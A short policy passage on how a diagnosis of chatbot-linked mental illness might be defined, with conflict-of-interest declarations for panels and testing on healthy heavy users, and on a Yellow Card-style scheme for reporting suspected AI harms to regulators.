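Agreement among experts does not make a definition valid. Experts also reached a consensus on excited delirium, at a 2008 conference with ties to the maker of the Taser. Members of a panel defining an AI-linked diagnosis should therefore declare any funding from chatbot companies or involvement in lawsuits. They should also test draft criteria on heavy chatbot users who are well, because a definition based only on patients can easily include healthy people.

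Doctors could also report suspected harm from AI the way they report the side effects of medicines, without needing a new diagnosis or proof of cause. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which patients and doctors use to report side effects to the medicines regulator. An adapted scheme could also cover suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, which a psychosis label would leave out.

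Such reports cannot show how common a harm is, because their number depends on publicity and on how many people use the product. They can show a cluster soon after a company releases a new version, and regulators could compare the size of that cluster with the number of users. Each report would need to include the date, the model and, with the patient's consent, the relevant messages. Regulators would also have to merge duplicates, since a patient, a relative and a doctor might all report the same illness.
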